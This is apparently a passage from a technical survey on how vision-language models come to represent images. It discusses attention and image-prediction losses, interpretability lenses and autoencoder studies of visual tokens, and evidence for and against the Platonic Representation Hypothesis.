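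The text loss must also teach the model which patches to attend to. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, tested this by having models count how many times a red and a blue line cross in a drawing, up to five times, so the researchers knew which patches mattered. In both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, the last answer token attended less to the patches with crossings than to the average patch, even after fine-tuning on the task with the ordinary text loss.

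They then added a loss that compares the model's attention over the patches with a target map centred on the crossings:

$$L_{\text{attention}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{\ell=1}^{K} D_{KL}\left(P \,\Vert\, Q_\ell\right)$$

Here *P* is the target and $Q_\ell$ is the attention in layer ℓ, averaged over heads. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when *P* and $Q_\ell$ match. With this loss, the crossings finally received more attention than the average patch, and accuracy improved.

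| Model | Before fine-tuning | Text loss | Text and attention losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 27.9% | 49.1% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 47.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% |

The text loss alone produced most of the improvement, even though attention still seemed to be in the wrong places. A few heads may have attended to the crossings, which the average over all heads would hide, or earlier layers may have already moved the information to other positions. The evidence that text guides attention only weakly is therefore stronger than the evidence that weak guidance causes wrong answers. The attention loss also needs a known target for every image. On RefCOCO, a test of finding described objects in photographs, it raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy only from 90.7% to 91.5%.

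### What the encoder learns beforehand

A pretrained encoder already has knowledge of images that it did not get from the caption loss. CLIP and SigLIP, two common encoders, learned through contrastive learning, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that an image's vector is close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions. This rewards encoding any visual detail that helps tell the right caption from the wrong ones, so here too language determines what the encoder learns to represent, even though the training doesn't involve next-token prediction.

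DINOv2 learned from images alone. One copy of the network learns to match another copy's output for a different view of the same picture, so it learns features that stay constant between views, whether or not people write about them. Kan and colleagues describe its successor, DINOv3, as good at local geometry and the boundaries of objects and their parts. They describe SigLIP2 as good at categories but spatially coarse.

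Krojer and colleagues trained adapters for both kinds of encoder in the same way. Captions from the CLIP and SigLIP models averaged 6.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the DINOv2 models. Some encoders do learn by predicting images. *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders* (2024) describes one that learned from sequences of image patches followed by text, with a squared error on the pixels of each patch and the usual cross-entropy on each word.

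### Learning to see from the text loss alone

Most vision-language models start with a pretrained encoder, which makes it hard to tell how much the text loss alone could teach them about images. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the encoder and trained models from scratch on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of images with associated text. A single layer turned image patches into vectors. The loss still covered only text tokens, so everything these models learned about images had to come from predicting text.

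For each of six model sizes, they also trained a twin that received identical text but had a fixed, meaningless vector in place of every patch. They measured the benefit of real images as

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{padding}} - L_{\text{image}}}{L_{\text{image}}}$$

On text that accompanied images, the twin's loss was 3.4% higher at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% higher at the largest. The gap grew roughly as compute to the power 0.256, or about 1.8 times for every tenfold increase in compute. This is good evidence that gradients flowing back from text can build useful visual processing almost from scratch. The comparison does not show what the models represent about an image, and the researchers caution that the trend may not hold outside the tested range.

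On text without images, the two losses stayed within about 0.13% of each other, and average scores on language tests were similar. On spatial problems posed only in words, the largest model trained with real images did better than its counterpart trained without real images, most consistently at localisation, navigation and planning. Circuit sharing may therefore work in both directions, with weights that learned from images also helping with text.

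In their earlier paper, the same researchers estimated that a model trained on both images and text needs 5 to 17% more total compute to match a text-only model's loss on text, depending on the share of image data.

### Predicting the image as well

Developers can compute a loss on visual tokens as well as text tokens. *Exploring Multi-Grained Concept Annotations for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) has an adjustable setting for the share of training examples in which only text tokens contribute to the loss. At 0, every token in every example contributes, and at 1, only text tokens do. The loss on visual tokens was larger than the loss on text, so the researchers multiplied the visual loss by 0.1.

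A model needs a finite list of possible image patches to predict them the way it predicts words. An image tokenizer provides this list by converting each patch into a vector and replacing that vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The entry's number serves as the token. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes a model that does this for images and sound and trains on them together with text under a single next-token objective. Such a model receives a direct training signal at image positions, so the argument that a perfect predictor must model the source of its data also applies to its images, at least as far as the codes preserve them.

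A model can learn to predict images without a codebook. The model in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) predicts words with the usual next-token loss and images with flow matching, which trains a network to turn noise into an image in small steps. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. Patches of the same image can attend to one another in both directions, so the model predicts a whole image from what came before, rather than one patch at a time.

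A loss on generated images does not necessarily affect how a model processes input images. According to *UniMore* (2026), the model Janus-Pro uses separate visual encodings for understanding and generation. In *VoT* (2026), Sun, Liao and colleagues trained a model to predict 1,024 tokens per image from a codebook of 65,536, but they froze the part used for understanding images and text, so the image loss could not change it.

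The choice of codebook also affects the loss on images and text. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) compares several codebooks in models trained on both kinds of prediction. The tokenizer with the lowest loss for generating images from text had the highest loss on text, and another showed the opposite pattern.

### Does a loss on images improve understanding?

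In *Autoregressive Semantic Visual Reconstruction Helps VLMs Understand Better* (2025), training models to predict the raw appearance of images did not improve their understanding and sometimes harmed it, but training them to predict codes that capture the image's meaning raised LLaVA-1.5's average score on 14 tests by 5%.

Kan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added an image loss to pretraining, weighted half as much as the text loss. The table compares models trained with different prediction targets on 500 billion tokens. DocVQA tests how well models read documents, and HallusionBench tests whether illusions or false assumptions about an image mislead them.

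| Target at image positions | RefCOCO | DocVQA | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 60.2 | 55.3 |
| Codes learned from pixels | 60.7 | 58.6 | 53.9 |
| Codes based on SigLIP2 | 63.0 | 59.3 | 54.8 |
| Codes based on DINOv3 and SigLIP2 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 56.5 |

Pixel codes lowered all three scores. Codes based on SigLIP2 made little difference. The researchers' explanation is that the model's own encoder is SigLIP2, so the target added little new information. The combined codes improved all three scores. After full training, they raised the RefCOCO score from 88.1 to 93.6, but DocVQA only from 94.1 to 94.4. The larger vocabulary slowed the finished model by 3.8%. On VisuLogic, a test of visual reasoning, the image loss raised the score from 23.1 to 25.7 when it applied only in pretraining, but to 23.6 when it continued into the later stages.

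Kan and colleagues tested whether access to DINOv3's knowledge was enough to explain the gain. They gave another model DINOv3's features as extra input, without an image loss, and its RefCOCO score fell slightly, to 60.9. But learning to reproduce another network's features is different from receiving them, so some of the gain may still come from copying DINOv3 rather than from prediction itself.

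Another reason not to equate this loss with next-token prediction on text is that VIVAS receives its images through SigLIP2, in which every patch has already attended to the whole image. The vector for one patch can therefore contain information about the next patch, whereas a language model has no access to the next word when predicting it. VIVAS may be able to recover part of the next patch's content from that vector without learning how images are put together.

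Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's 2026 method needs no codebook, because it uses the language model's own vocabulary. It builds on the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an activation to find out which words that activation favours. If an image shows a cat, the patches inside a box around it (the set *P*) should favour "cat" and the remaining patches (*R*) should not:

$$L_{\text{lens}} = -\frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{s \in P} \ln p(\text{cat} \mid h_s) - \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{s \in R} \ln\big(1 - p(\text{cat} \mid h_s)\big)$$

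They fine-tuned models with this loss, at half weight, alongside the text loss. Maps of where the model locates the cat became much sharper, as expected, since the loss trains this directly. POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture, is more informative. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on it was 90.5% after fine-tuning with the text loss and 93.9% with both losses. When they fine-tuned the model only on RefCOCO, its POPE score fell slightly with the text loss, from 86.8% to 86.3%, but rose to 87.9% with both. The added loss barely helped with general questions about images, where the VQAv2 score changed from 80.6 to 80.9.

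The method needs boxes around objects, which most image collections lack. *DV-SFT* (2026) proposes a related loss that takes its labels from the words in each image patch.

The lens loss applies to the last layer's output at image positions, but no text position reads that output. It must therefore improve answers through changes in earlier layers, or in weights that text positions share. Yet applying the loss directly to the middle layers worked less well, with a POPE score of 91.4%. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki suggest that the output matrix fits the last layer best, so a loss that passes through this matrix gives a clearer signal there.

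## What do image representations inside the language model resemble?

The caption loss does not require the vector for a patch of grass to resemble the vector for the word "grass". But when the language model is frozen, the adapter can lower the loss only by putting image information into a form that weights learned from text can already handle.

### One matrix between two frozen networks

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected several image encoders to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, using a single matrix as the adapter. They trained only the matrix, on images with captions, and called this set-up LiMBeR. A matrix can rotate, stretch or drop parts of the encoder's output, but it can't do the nonlinear processing usually needed to recognise an object, so either the encoder has already done that processing or GPT-J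 must do it with weights learned from text.

The encoders differed in how much language was used to train them. BEIT learned by predicting hidden parts of images, without any words. NFRN50 learned to sort images into named classes, and CLIP learned to match images with whole captions. As a baseline, the researchers tried NFRN50 with random weights. In the table, the caption score is higher when a caption uses informative words that people also used for the same image. The last column gives accuracy on questions about images when the prompt included four solved examples.

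| Image encoder | Language in its training | Caption score | Named the right animal | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFRN50, random weights | None | 5.0 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| BEIT | None | 18.9 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NFRN50 | Class names | 28.5 | 43% | 39.2% |
| CLIP | Captions | 43.9 | 59% | 40.3% |

GPT-J got 37.0% of the questions right with no image, so most of the accuracy in the last column comes from guessing. With BEIT's visual tokens, it did worse than with no image. The captions are better evidence that image information reached GPT-J. A comparison model used the same CLIP encoder, but the researchers also trained the encoder and some extra layers inside GPT-J, and its caption score was only 38.7.

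BEIT's captions often named something similar to what the image showed. For each of 50 kinds of animal, Merullo and colleagues found the animal that the captions most often named in its place. With BEIT, the two shared 62% of their listed properties, such as claws or stripes, close to the figures for NFRN50 (68%) and CLIP (59%). Any two animals share some properties, so this is only modest evidence that BEIT passes on an animal's appearance without its name.

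BEIT itself mostly lacked the information needed to name things. Linear probes trained directly on the encoders also found less information about fine categories in BEIT than in the other two. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT with extra training on image classification, its caption score rose from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's. GPT-J's ability to name things therefore depended largely on whether the encoder had learned to group images the way words do.

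The comparison has two limitations. The researchers did not control for the number of visual tokens per image, which was 2 for NFRN50, 144 for CLIP and 196 for BEIT. GPT-J can also fill in details from its knowledge of text. Once it has written "the beach", it may add a sandcastle even if it has no visual information about one.

LiMBeR also tests only GPT-J's output. A frozen model could in principle produce good captions from vectors that resemble none of its text activations, so later studies examined the activations themselves.

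### Text features from the same layer

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used a linear adapter to connect CLIP to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chatbot model with 26 layers, and kept both networks frozen. Because the language model never changed, sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma's text activations still described the features it uses for text. Venhoff and colleagues could therefore test at each layer whether the same features also describe visual tokens.

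The researchers used three measures. The first is the squared reconstruction error of each layer's autoencoder, averaged over the visual tokens. The second is the share of the autoencoder's features that a visual token activates, which should be small if a few text features describe the token well. For the third, they discarded features that were active on many different inputs, took the three most active remaining features for each image, and asked GPT-4o whether the description of any of them matched something in the picture.

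In the early layers, the autoencoders reconstructed visual tokens poorly, used many features, and rarely produced a matching description. All three measures improved with depth and converged around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the encoder's output is mismatched with the early layers of the language model, and that visual tokens take the form of text features only in the middle and later layers.

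The high early error may come partly from the vectors' length. A vector ten times as long produces a hundred times the squared error for the same relative mistake, and Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens in other language models are often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens. The matching descriptions are better evidence because they depend on which features are most active.

The late convergence also does not occur in every model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurements with more language models. Visual tokens again moved towards the text features in later layers of Gemma, but not in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though that model also learned to answer questions about images.

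Kravets and colleagues then added the reconstruction error to the ordinary text loss when training the adapter. This made visual tokens match the text features from the start in every language model tested, and matching descriptions became more than three times as common on average. Gemma-2-2b-it generally did slightly worse on standard tests, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved on most of them. If a language model needed visual tokens to look like text features of the same layer, the extra loss should have helped much more consistently.

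### Single words and words in context

Another way to find out what a visual token resembles is to look for the nearest word. The embedding lens compares an activation *h* with the vectors $e_w$ that the model uses for tokens at its input, whereas the logit lens uses the vectors $u_w$ from the output matrix:

$$\text{embedding lens: } \max_w\, \cos(h, e_w) \qquad\qquad \text{logit lens: } \max_w\, h \cdot u_w$$

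Both compare activations from every layer with the same fixed list of words and word pieces. But even an ordinary word's activation soon stops resembling its entry in that list, because attention mixes in context. Krojer and colleagues therefore proposed LatentLens, which compares visual tokens with the activations of words partway through the model.

They first ran about 3 million short descriptions of parts of images through the language model and stored the activations of the words at eight layers, with up to 20 examples of each vocabulary token. For a given visual token, they then searched for the stored activation that points in the most similar direction:

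$$\max_{j,\,t,\,m}\ \cos\big(h,\ r^{(m)}_{j,t}\big)$$

where $r^{(m)}_{j,t}$ is the activation at layer *m* for token *t* of description *j*. The best match can come from any stored layer, whichever layer *h* comes from. For a patch that shows part of a church tower, one close match was the word "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

To score the three methods, the researchers gave GPT-5 the image with the patch and its eight neighbours outlined, along with the five best-matching words. They counted a visual token as interpretable if GPT-5 judged at least one word to be related to the image. They tested nine models they had trained themselves, combining three language models with three encoders, and six existing vision-language models. Averaged over models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit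 lens.

Results varied widely between models around this average. LatentLens reached 86% on Molmo-7B-D but only 33 to 35% on two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The logit lens did much better near the output, where it found matches for 60 to 80% of visual tokens in the models built on the language model OLMo.

An example from Krojer and colleagues shows why the two lenses can disagree even when both work. In an image containing text, LatentLens matched one patch with "couch", the word printed there, while the logit lens gave "potato". The frozen language model had apparently processed the picture of the word as it would the word itself, and was predicting what comes next. The logit lens is therefore a poor guide to what is in a patch when the model can predict what follows it.

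Krojer and colleagues also recorded which layer the best matches came from. Visual tokens entering OLMo from the SigLIP encoder most resembled text activations from layer 8. With Qwen2 and the same encoder, the closest text activations were from layer 16, whichever layer the visual tokens were in. In the existing models, visual tokens in early layers also most resembled text activations from later layers, though in Qwen2-VL-7B the match was only as late as layer 4.

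A plausible reason is that a text token enters the model as the vector for an isolated word and takes several layers to absorb its context, while a visual token has already absorbed its context in the encoder. A visual token also changes much less than a text token across the layers of a frozen language model. In the models that Krojer and colleagues trained, a visual token's cosine similarity to its starting vector often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while the similarity for text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

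### Why both results about the early layers can hold

Venhoff and colleagues found that visual tokens do not resemble text in the early layers, while Krojer and colleagues found that they resemble text from the moment they enter the language model. Both results can be true because Venhoff and colleagues compared visual tokens with text features from the same layer, whereas Krojer and colleagues compared them with text from any layer.

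Suppose a visual token enters the model already resembling the model's layer-12 representation of the word "clocks", and then hardly changes. An autoencoder trained on layer 2 would reconstruct the token poorly, because text at that layer has absorbed little of its context. LatentLens would still find the match, because it also searches later layers. An autoencoder trained on layer 12 would reconstruct the token well, because text representations at that layer resemble it. The reconstruction error would therefore fall between the two layers, making it look as if the image had slowly turned into language, even though its representation had stayed almost the same.

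In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the early layers help process images. They retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B so that its visual tokens skipped the first layers and joined the text at a later layer. The average score over a range of tests was 52.7 for the ordinary model, 53.3 when visual tokens entered at layer 5, and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10. The model evidently loses little when its early layers don't process the image.

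Visual tokens may change so little partly because their vectors are very long. An update of ordinary size to the residual stream barely changes the direction of a very long vector. When Fan and colleagues shrank the visual tokens to a hundredth of their length before the first layer, the early layers changed them much as they change text, and the model understood images less well. This fits the idea that the adapter learns to make visual tokens long so that they pass through the early layers nearly intact. However, the model had never trained on such short visual tokens, and that alone could have made its understanding worse.

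Some of the evidence still doesn't fit this explanation. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens mostly resembled text from layers 8 to 16 of models with 28 or 32 layers, or roughly a quarter to just over half of the way up. Gemma's visual tokens converged with the text features at layer 18 of 26, or about 70%, which is later than expected if the text only had to reach the layers that the visual tokens already resembled. The result for Llama is harder to explain. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens in Llama-3-8B resembled text from the middle layers, so the same-layer comparison should have improved there, but Kravets and colleagues saw no such improvement in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

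Length may explain this too. Visual tokens in Llama-3-8B were among the longest that Krojer and colleagues measured, and reconstruction error depends heavily on length, while cosine similarity does not depend on it. A direct test would be to rescale visual tokens from an early layer to the length of text activations and apply an autoencoder from a middle layer. If the account above is right, the middle-layer autoencoder should describe them much better than the early layer's own autoencoder does.

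### When a match means little

Every vector has a nearest vocabulary entry, even if the vector carries no information. Fan and colleagues found many such vectors among the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5. Some, which they call sink tokens, were almost identical in every image. At the input, the nearest vocabulary entries for the two kinds of sink token were the word pieces "igh" and "jav", regardless of the image. A larger group of "dead" tokens, about 30% of the total, also varied little between images and received little attention from the text. Removing the dead tokens raised the model's average score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

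The remaining visual tokens, about 60%, carry information specific to the image, and Fan and colleagues call these tokens "alive". LatentLens found a similar share of visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5, 55 to 62%, to be interpretable. The two methods may be picking out largely the same tokens, but the similar percentages don't establish that.

The percentage of interpretable tokens also depends on who decides what counts as a match. Krojer and colleagues checked GPT-5's judgements against their own on 1,020 cases and found 84% agreement, with a respectable Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The criterion was generous, since one related word out of five was enough, even if it named something in another part of the picture.

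LatentLens also had an advantage because its reference texts all describe images. Even a poor match is likely to be a word such as "white" or "building", which fits many photographs. The other two lenses search the model's whole vocabulary, including fragments of computer code. The comparison with 32% and 24% therefore tests the use of context and the use of words that suit pictures together.

Two of Krojer and colleagues' results help to estimate how much this matters. After only 100 training steps, when the adapter had learned very little, LatentLens still made about 12% of visual tokens interpretable. In another experiment, they trained an adapter only to help the model answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image. About 38% of visual tokens were then interpretable, but they kept matching the same few words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". The same model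 trained on captions reached 72%, well above both figures, so most of the resemblance is probably real. But the 33 to 35% in the two large models could be mostly matches to generic words.

A stricter criterion gives much lower numbers. Fan and colleagues took visual tokens from inside the outlines of labelled objects and checked whether the object's label was among the five nearest words in the input vocabulary. It was for only about 2% of these tokens at the input and about 10% after the seventh layer. The test is harsh, since a patch of a dog's ear may reasonably resemble "fur" or "brown" more than "dog".

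Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, used a comparison with a built-in control. Their hypothesis is that a model places inputs with similar meanings close together in its middle layers, whether they are English, Chinese, code or images, and that its main training language organises this shared space. For 1,000 photographs, they measured how similar the model's activations for each image were to those for its own caption, and subtracted the average similarity for captions of other images:

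$$\Delta = \cos(h_{\text{image}}, h_{\text{own caption}}) - \overline{\cos}(h_{\text{image}}, h_{\text{other caption}})$$

The difference was positive in LLaVA-7B and in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text together from the start. A general similarity between all images and all captions could not produce this result. In LLaVA, some of the similarity may come from the CLIP encoder's training on captions, so the Chameleon result is stronger evidence that predicting tokens can lead a model to represent images and text similarly. The researchers also gave LLaVA images of a single colour and applied the logit lens to the patches. In some middle layers, the top word for a little over 20% of the patches was the name of the colour.

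Even when a word fits the image, it may be attached to the wrong patch. Kravets and colleagues checked whether the visual token that most strongly activated an object's feature was inside that object's outline. In Gemma-2-2b-it, it was 93% of the time with the DINOv2 encoder but only 20% of the time with CLIP. A "cat" feature, for example, could be most active on a patch of background. CLIP's training rewards a good summary of the whole image and does little to keep information about an object in the patches that show it.

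A high score on LatentLens does not mean that the model describes images well. With Llama-3-8B, visual tokens from DINOv2 were interpretable 77% of the time and those from SigLIP 62%, even though the model wrote much worse captions with DINOv2. Krojer and colleagues say they did not study how the resemblances they found affect the model's behaviour.

### Do text directions change what the model reports?

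If a model represents the patch of a red square much like the word "red", then replacing that patch's activation with one for "blue" should change the model's answer. Wu and colleagues tested this in Chameleon using images with two colours. They changed only the patches of one colour, from a chosen layer onwards, using the output vectors for the colour words. The second colour was a control, because an edit that merely made the model more likely to write "blue" would have affected the answers about both colours. The edits reliably led the model to report the new colour, so Chameleon can use word-derived directions at image positions.

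In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) got a different result with LLaVA-Next, which combines a CLIP encoder with a language model fine-tuned on images. They first computed a direction from images alone, by averaging the activations for photographs of each of two kinds of object and subtracting one average from the other. Adding this direction at every image position changed what the model described while keeping much of the scene. When they shifted the activations for a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic.

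They then repeated the experiment with directions taken from the names of the objects, using either the model's output vectors or its activations for the words at the layer they were editing. Neither kind worked better than random directions. A linear probe could read the kind of object from the image positions throughout the model, and changing that information altered the answer. But the model did not seem to encode it along the same directions as the corresponding words.

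Krojer and colleagues' results suggest one reason for the failure. If visual tokens in early layers resemble text from the middle layers, neither output vectors nor text activations from the same early layer are the right vectors to add. The natural next test would be to edit early image positions with text activations from a middle layer, which Rajaram and colleagues did not report doing. Chameleon also differs from LLaVA-Next in its training, and a plain colour is a much simpler property than a kind of object.

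Rajaram and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a mixture of text and image activations from LLaVA-Next. People who inspected the features found that the share representing the same thing in both text and images grew with depth, in line with what Venhoff and colleagues found in Gemma. But edits to image positions had less and less effect in deeper layers, and the model could still write coherent descriptions when the researchers erased every image position after layer 12. Visual tokens may therefore come to share most features with text only after the model has copied what it needs from them into the text positions.

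The erasure experiment is weaker support for this than it first appears, because the coherence score measures whether the text is well formed, not whether it accurately describes the image. A model that had lost the image could still write fluent sentences about something else. The weakening effect of the edits supports the same conclusion and does not have this problem.

Kravets and colleagues found that text features can control how a model describes an image once training has put visual tokens into the same form. In the models they trained with the additional reconstruction loss, they subtracted the text feature for an object from the patches that showed it, or added the feature for another object in its place. The model then described a running dog as a running cat, and its description of the rest of the scene stayed the same. These edits removed objects 35% better and replaced them 47%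 better than the best methods that edit the image encoder. Because the extra loss had trained visual tokens to match text features, the result doesn't show whether a model with an ordinary adapter uses those features when it processes an image.

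## Why can a text-trained model read image features after so little training?

Merullo and colleagues got GPT-J, which was pretrained without images, to caption photographs by training a single matrix. Complete vision-language models need little more training. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) first trained an adapter on one million captioned images, with the encoder and language model frozen. They then fine-tuned the combined model on 3.5 million examples, 1.5 million of which contained only text.

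There are several possible explanations. Image and text models may develop similar representations because pictures and sentences have common causes in the world. Text alone may teach a model a lot about how things look. Captions may already have shaped the image encoder, as they did with CLIP. Or the success may come mostly from the adapter, which learns to translate between two unrelated representations. More than one of these explanations can be true, and testing image encoders trained without text helps distinguish between them.

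### Common causes

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things, which correspond here to images and sentences.

Their argument starts from a simplified world in which each event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones. A network learns contrastively to tell observations that occur close together in time from those that don't. With perfect training, the dot product of two observations' vectors is

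$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \ln \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c$$

where *c* is a constant. Suppose umbrellas appear 10% of the time overall but 40% of the time near rain. The logarithm is then ln 4, or about 1.39. Pictures of rain and umbrellas occur together exactly as often as sentences about them do in this world, so an image network and a text network both arrive at 1.39.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why real networks should move towards such a shared arrangement. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also found that the similarities between colours are roughly the same whether calculated from images or from text, and that both sets of similarities resemble those in human perception.

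If the hypothesis is right, an adapter needs little training because the image and text representations already have a similar layout. Huh and colleagues compare this to William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether someone born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. They cite evidence that children born blind quickly learn to do this after gaining sight.

But the mathematical argument doesn't cover language models. The next-token loss depends on dot products between contexts and tokens, not between two contexts, so it doesn't directly determine which contexts end up close together. Real photographs also have many possible captions.

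### How similar are the representations?

Huh and colleagues measured similarity by checking whether two models agree about which items are close together. Take a photograph of a brown dog on a beach. Suppose an image model's two nearest photographs show a brown horse on a beach and an empty beach. A language model places the dog's caption nearest to the captions for a white dog in a garden and the brown horse on a beach. The models share one neighbour out of two, so this item scores 0.5. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all *n* image-caption pairs:

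$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i) \rvert}{k}$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of the *k* items nearest to item *i*. With 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and *k* = 10, the highest score was 0.16, which means the two models shared an average of 1.6 of ten neighbours. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect match is noise or a real difference. Better language models tended to score higher.

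Part of the apparent convergence on other measures comes from the size of the models, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Wider models can score higher on some measures even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best score found. The researchers corrected for both by shuffling the pairing of images and captions, finding the threshold τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and rescaling:

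$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares similarities across the whole collection, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They conclude that models' representations are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

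Even this agreement is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the image-only encoder DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA. Their agreement score was 0.135 when neighbours came from a collection of 1,024 items but only 0.008 when they came from 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score between image and language models held steady when *k*, the number of neighbours compared, grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1% of items.

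In a small collection, the nearest match to a sports car may be any other car. In a large one, the image model's nearest matches can be cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same make. A score of 0.008 among 15 million items is still far above chance, but it is strong evidence that the two models do not have the same representation.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models no longer followed the earlier trend of better models aligning more closely with DINOv2. The trend partly continued on tests closer to next-token prediction.

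*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations cannot converge to a statistical model of reality, because such a model is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations. These are reasonable objections to the philosophical claim of convergence, but an adapter can use a similar layout in image and text features whatever produced it.

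### What captions leave out

Huh and colleagues accept that image and text models can align only so far, because images and language can't convey all the same things. For example, language can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can't express a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". In their tests, more detailed captions improved alignment.

Koepke and colleagues took this further with captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection of images sorted into classes. To compare two models, they calculated the distances between all pairs of items in each model, then correlated the two sets of distances. Agreement between image and language models levelled off at captions of 100 to 250 words, reaching only 51–58% of the agreement between two image models. Different language models agreed closely with one another at every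 caption length. The researchers conclude that image and language models organise fine detail differently, and that information missing from the captions explains only part of the gap. This is plausible, but a 500-word caption still omits much of a photograph, and longer captions may mostly repeat what shorter ones say.

Images and text also differ in how evenly they use their tokens. In natural language, a few words are very common and most are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law. *Analyzing the Language of Visual Tokens* (Chan, Corona and colleagues, 2024) found that image tokens from learned codebooks are used more evenly. Almost every codebook entry appeared within the first 100 images, while captions introduced new words much more slowly. Image tokens also tended to represent parts of objects and had less grammatical structure than words.

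Some of this contrast comes from counting by image rather than by token. One codebook has 1,024 entries and represents each image as 256 tokens, so 100 images supply 25,600 tokens, while 100 short captions may contain only about a thousand words. Chan and colleagues left continuous visual tokens, such as those adapters produce, to future work. The difference in frequencies probably matters more for a model that predicts image tokens than for one that only takes them as input.

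### What text teaches about images

Text contains a lot of information about how things look. Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited by Huh and colleagues, asked language models to write code that draws pictures. Other networks then learned decent visual representations from those pictures alone.

Han and colleagues tested how text pretraining affects later performance on images. They trained language models of 340 million to 13 billion parameters on anywhere from zero to 100 billion tokens of web text, then connected each one to an image encoder in the same way. More text generally led to better answers about images. Since the later training was the same for every model, the adapter can't be the whole explanation.

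The researchers then varied the kind of text while keeping the amount fixed. Text describing objects, colours and spatial relations helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off. Code, mathematics and other reasoning text kept helping until they made up about 75% of the data. The best blend in one search had 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text. It scored 32.7 on average, only two points above the worst blend, and they used a single random seed, so the search is weak evidence for those exact proportions.

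General reasoning learned from text explains much of the gain better than knowledge of how things look. The model can apply this reasoning once it has usable information from the image. If visual knowledge were the main benefit of text, descriptions of the visual world should have mattered more than code. Recognising what is in the image depended more on the later training. Removing examples that taught perception lowered scores most on reading text and charts and on general visual questions.

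### Encoders trained without text

An image encoder can partly match a language model's representations without being trained on captions. GPT-J's captions were often roughly right when it used BEIT, an encoder trained without text, and LatentLens often matched visual tokens from DINOv2, another image-only encoder, with relevant words. Language training does improve the match, as Huh and colleagues found that CLIP encoders aligned best with language models.

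Han and colleagues also compared a CLIP-style encoder, which learns from captioned images, with DINOv2 and MAE, which learn from images alone. As the share of reasoning text in pretraining rose, models with each of the three encoders improved almost identically on visual questions that need reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning text doesn't require an encoder trained on captions. Results on questions that mainly test perception varied with the encoder.

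Restricting what the adapter can do helps show how much it contributes. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) connected DINOv2 to the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B with a map that can rotate the space but not stretch it, fitted on 1,014 image-caption pairs. For new images, the correct caption ranked first among 1,000 candidates 13.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. With 30,000 pairs, the figure rose to 24.0%.

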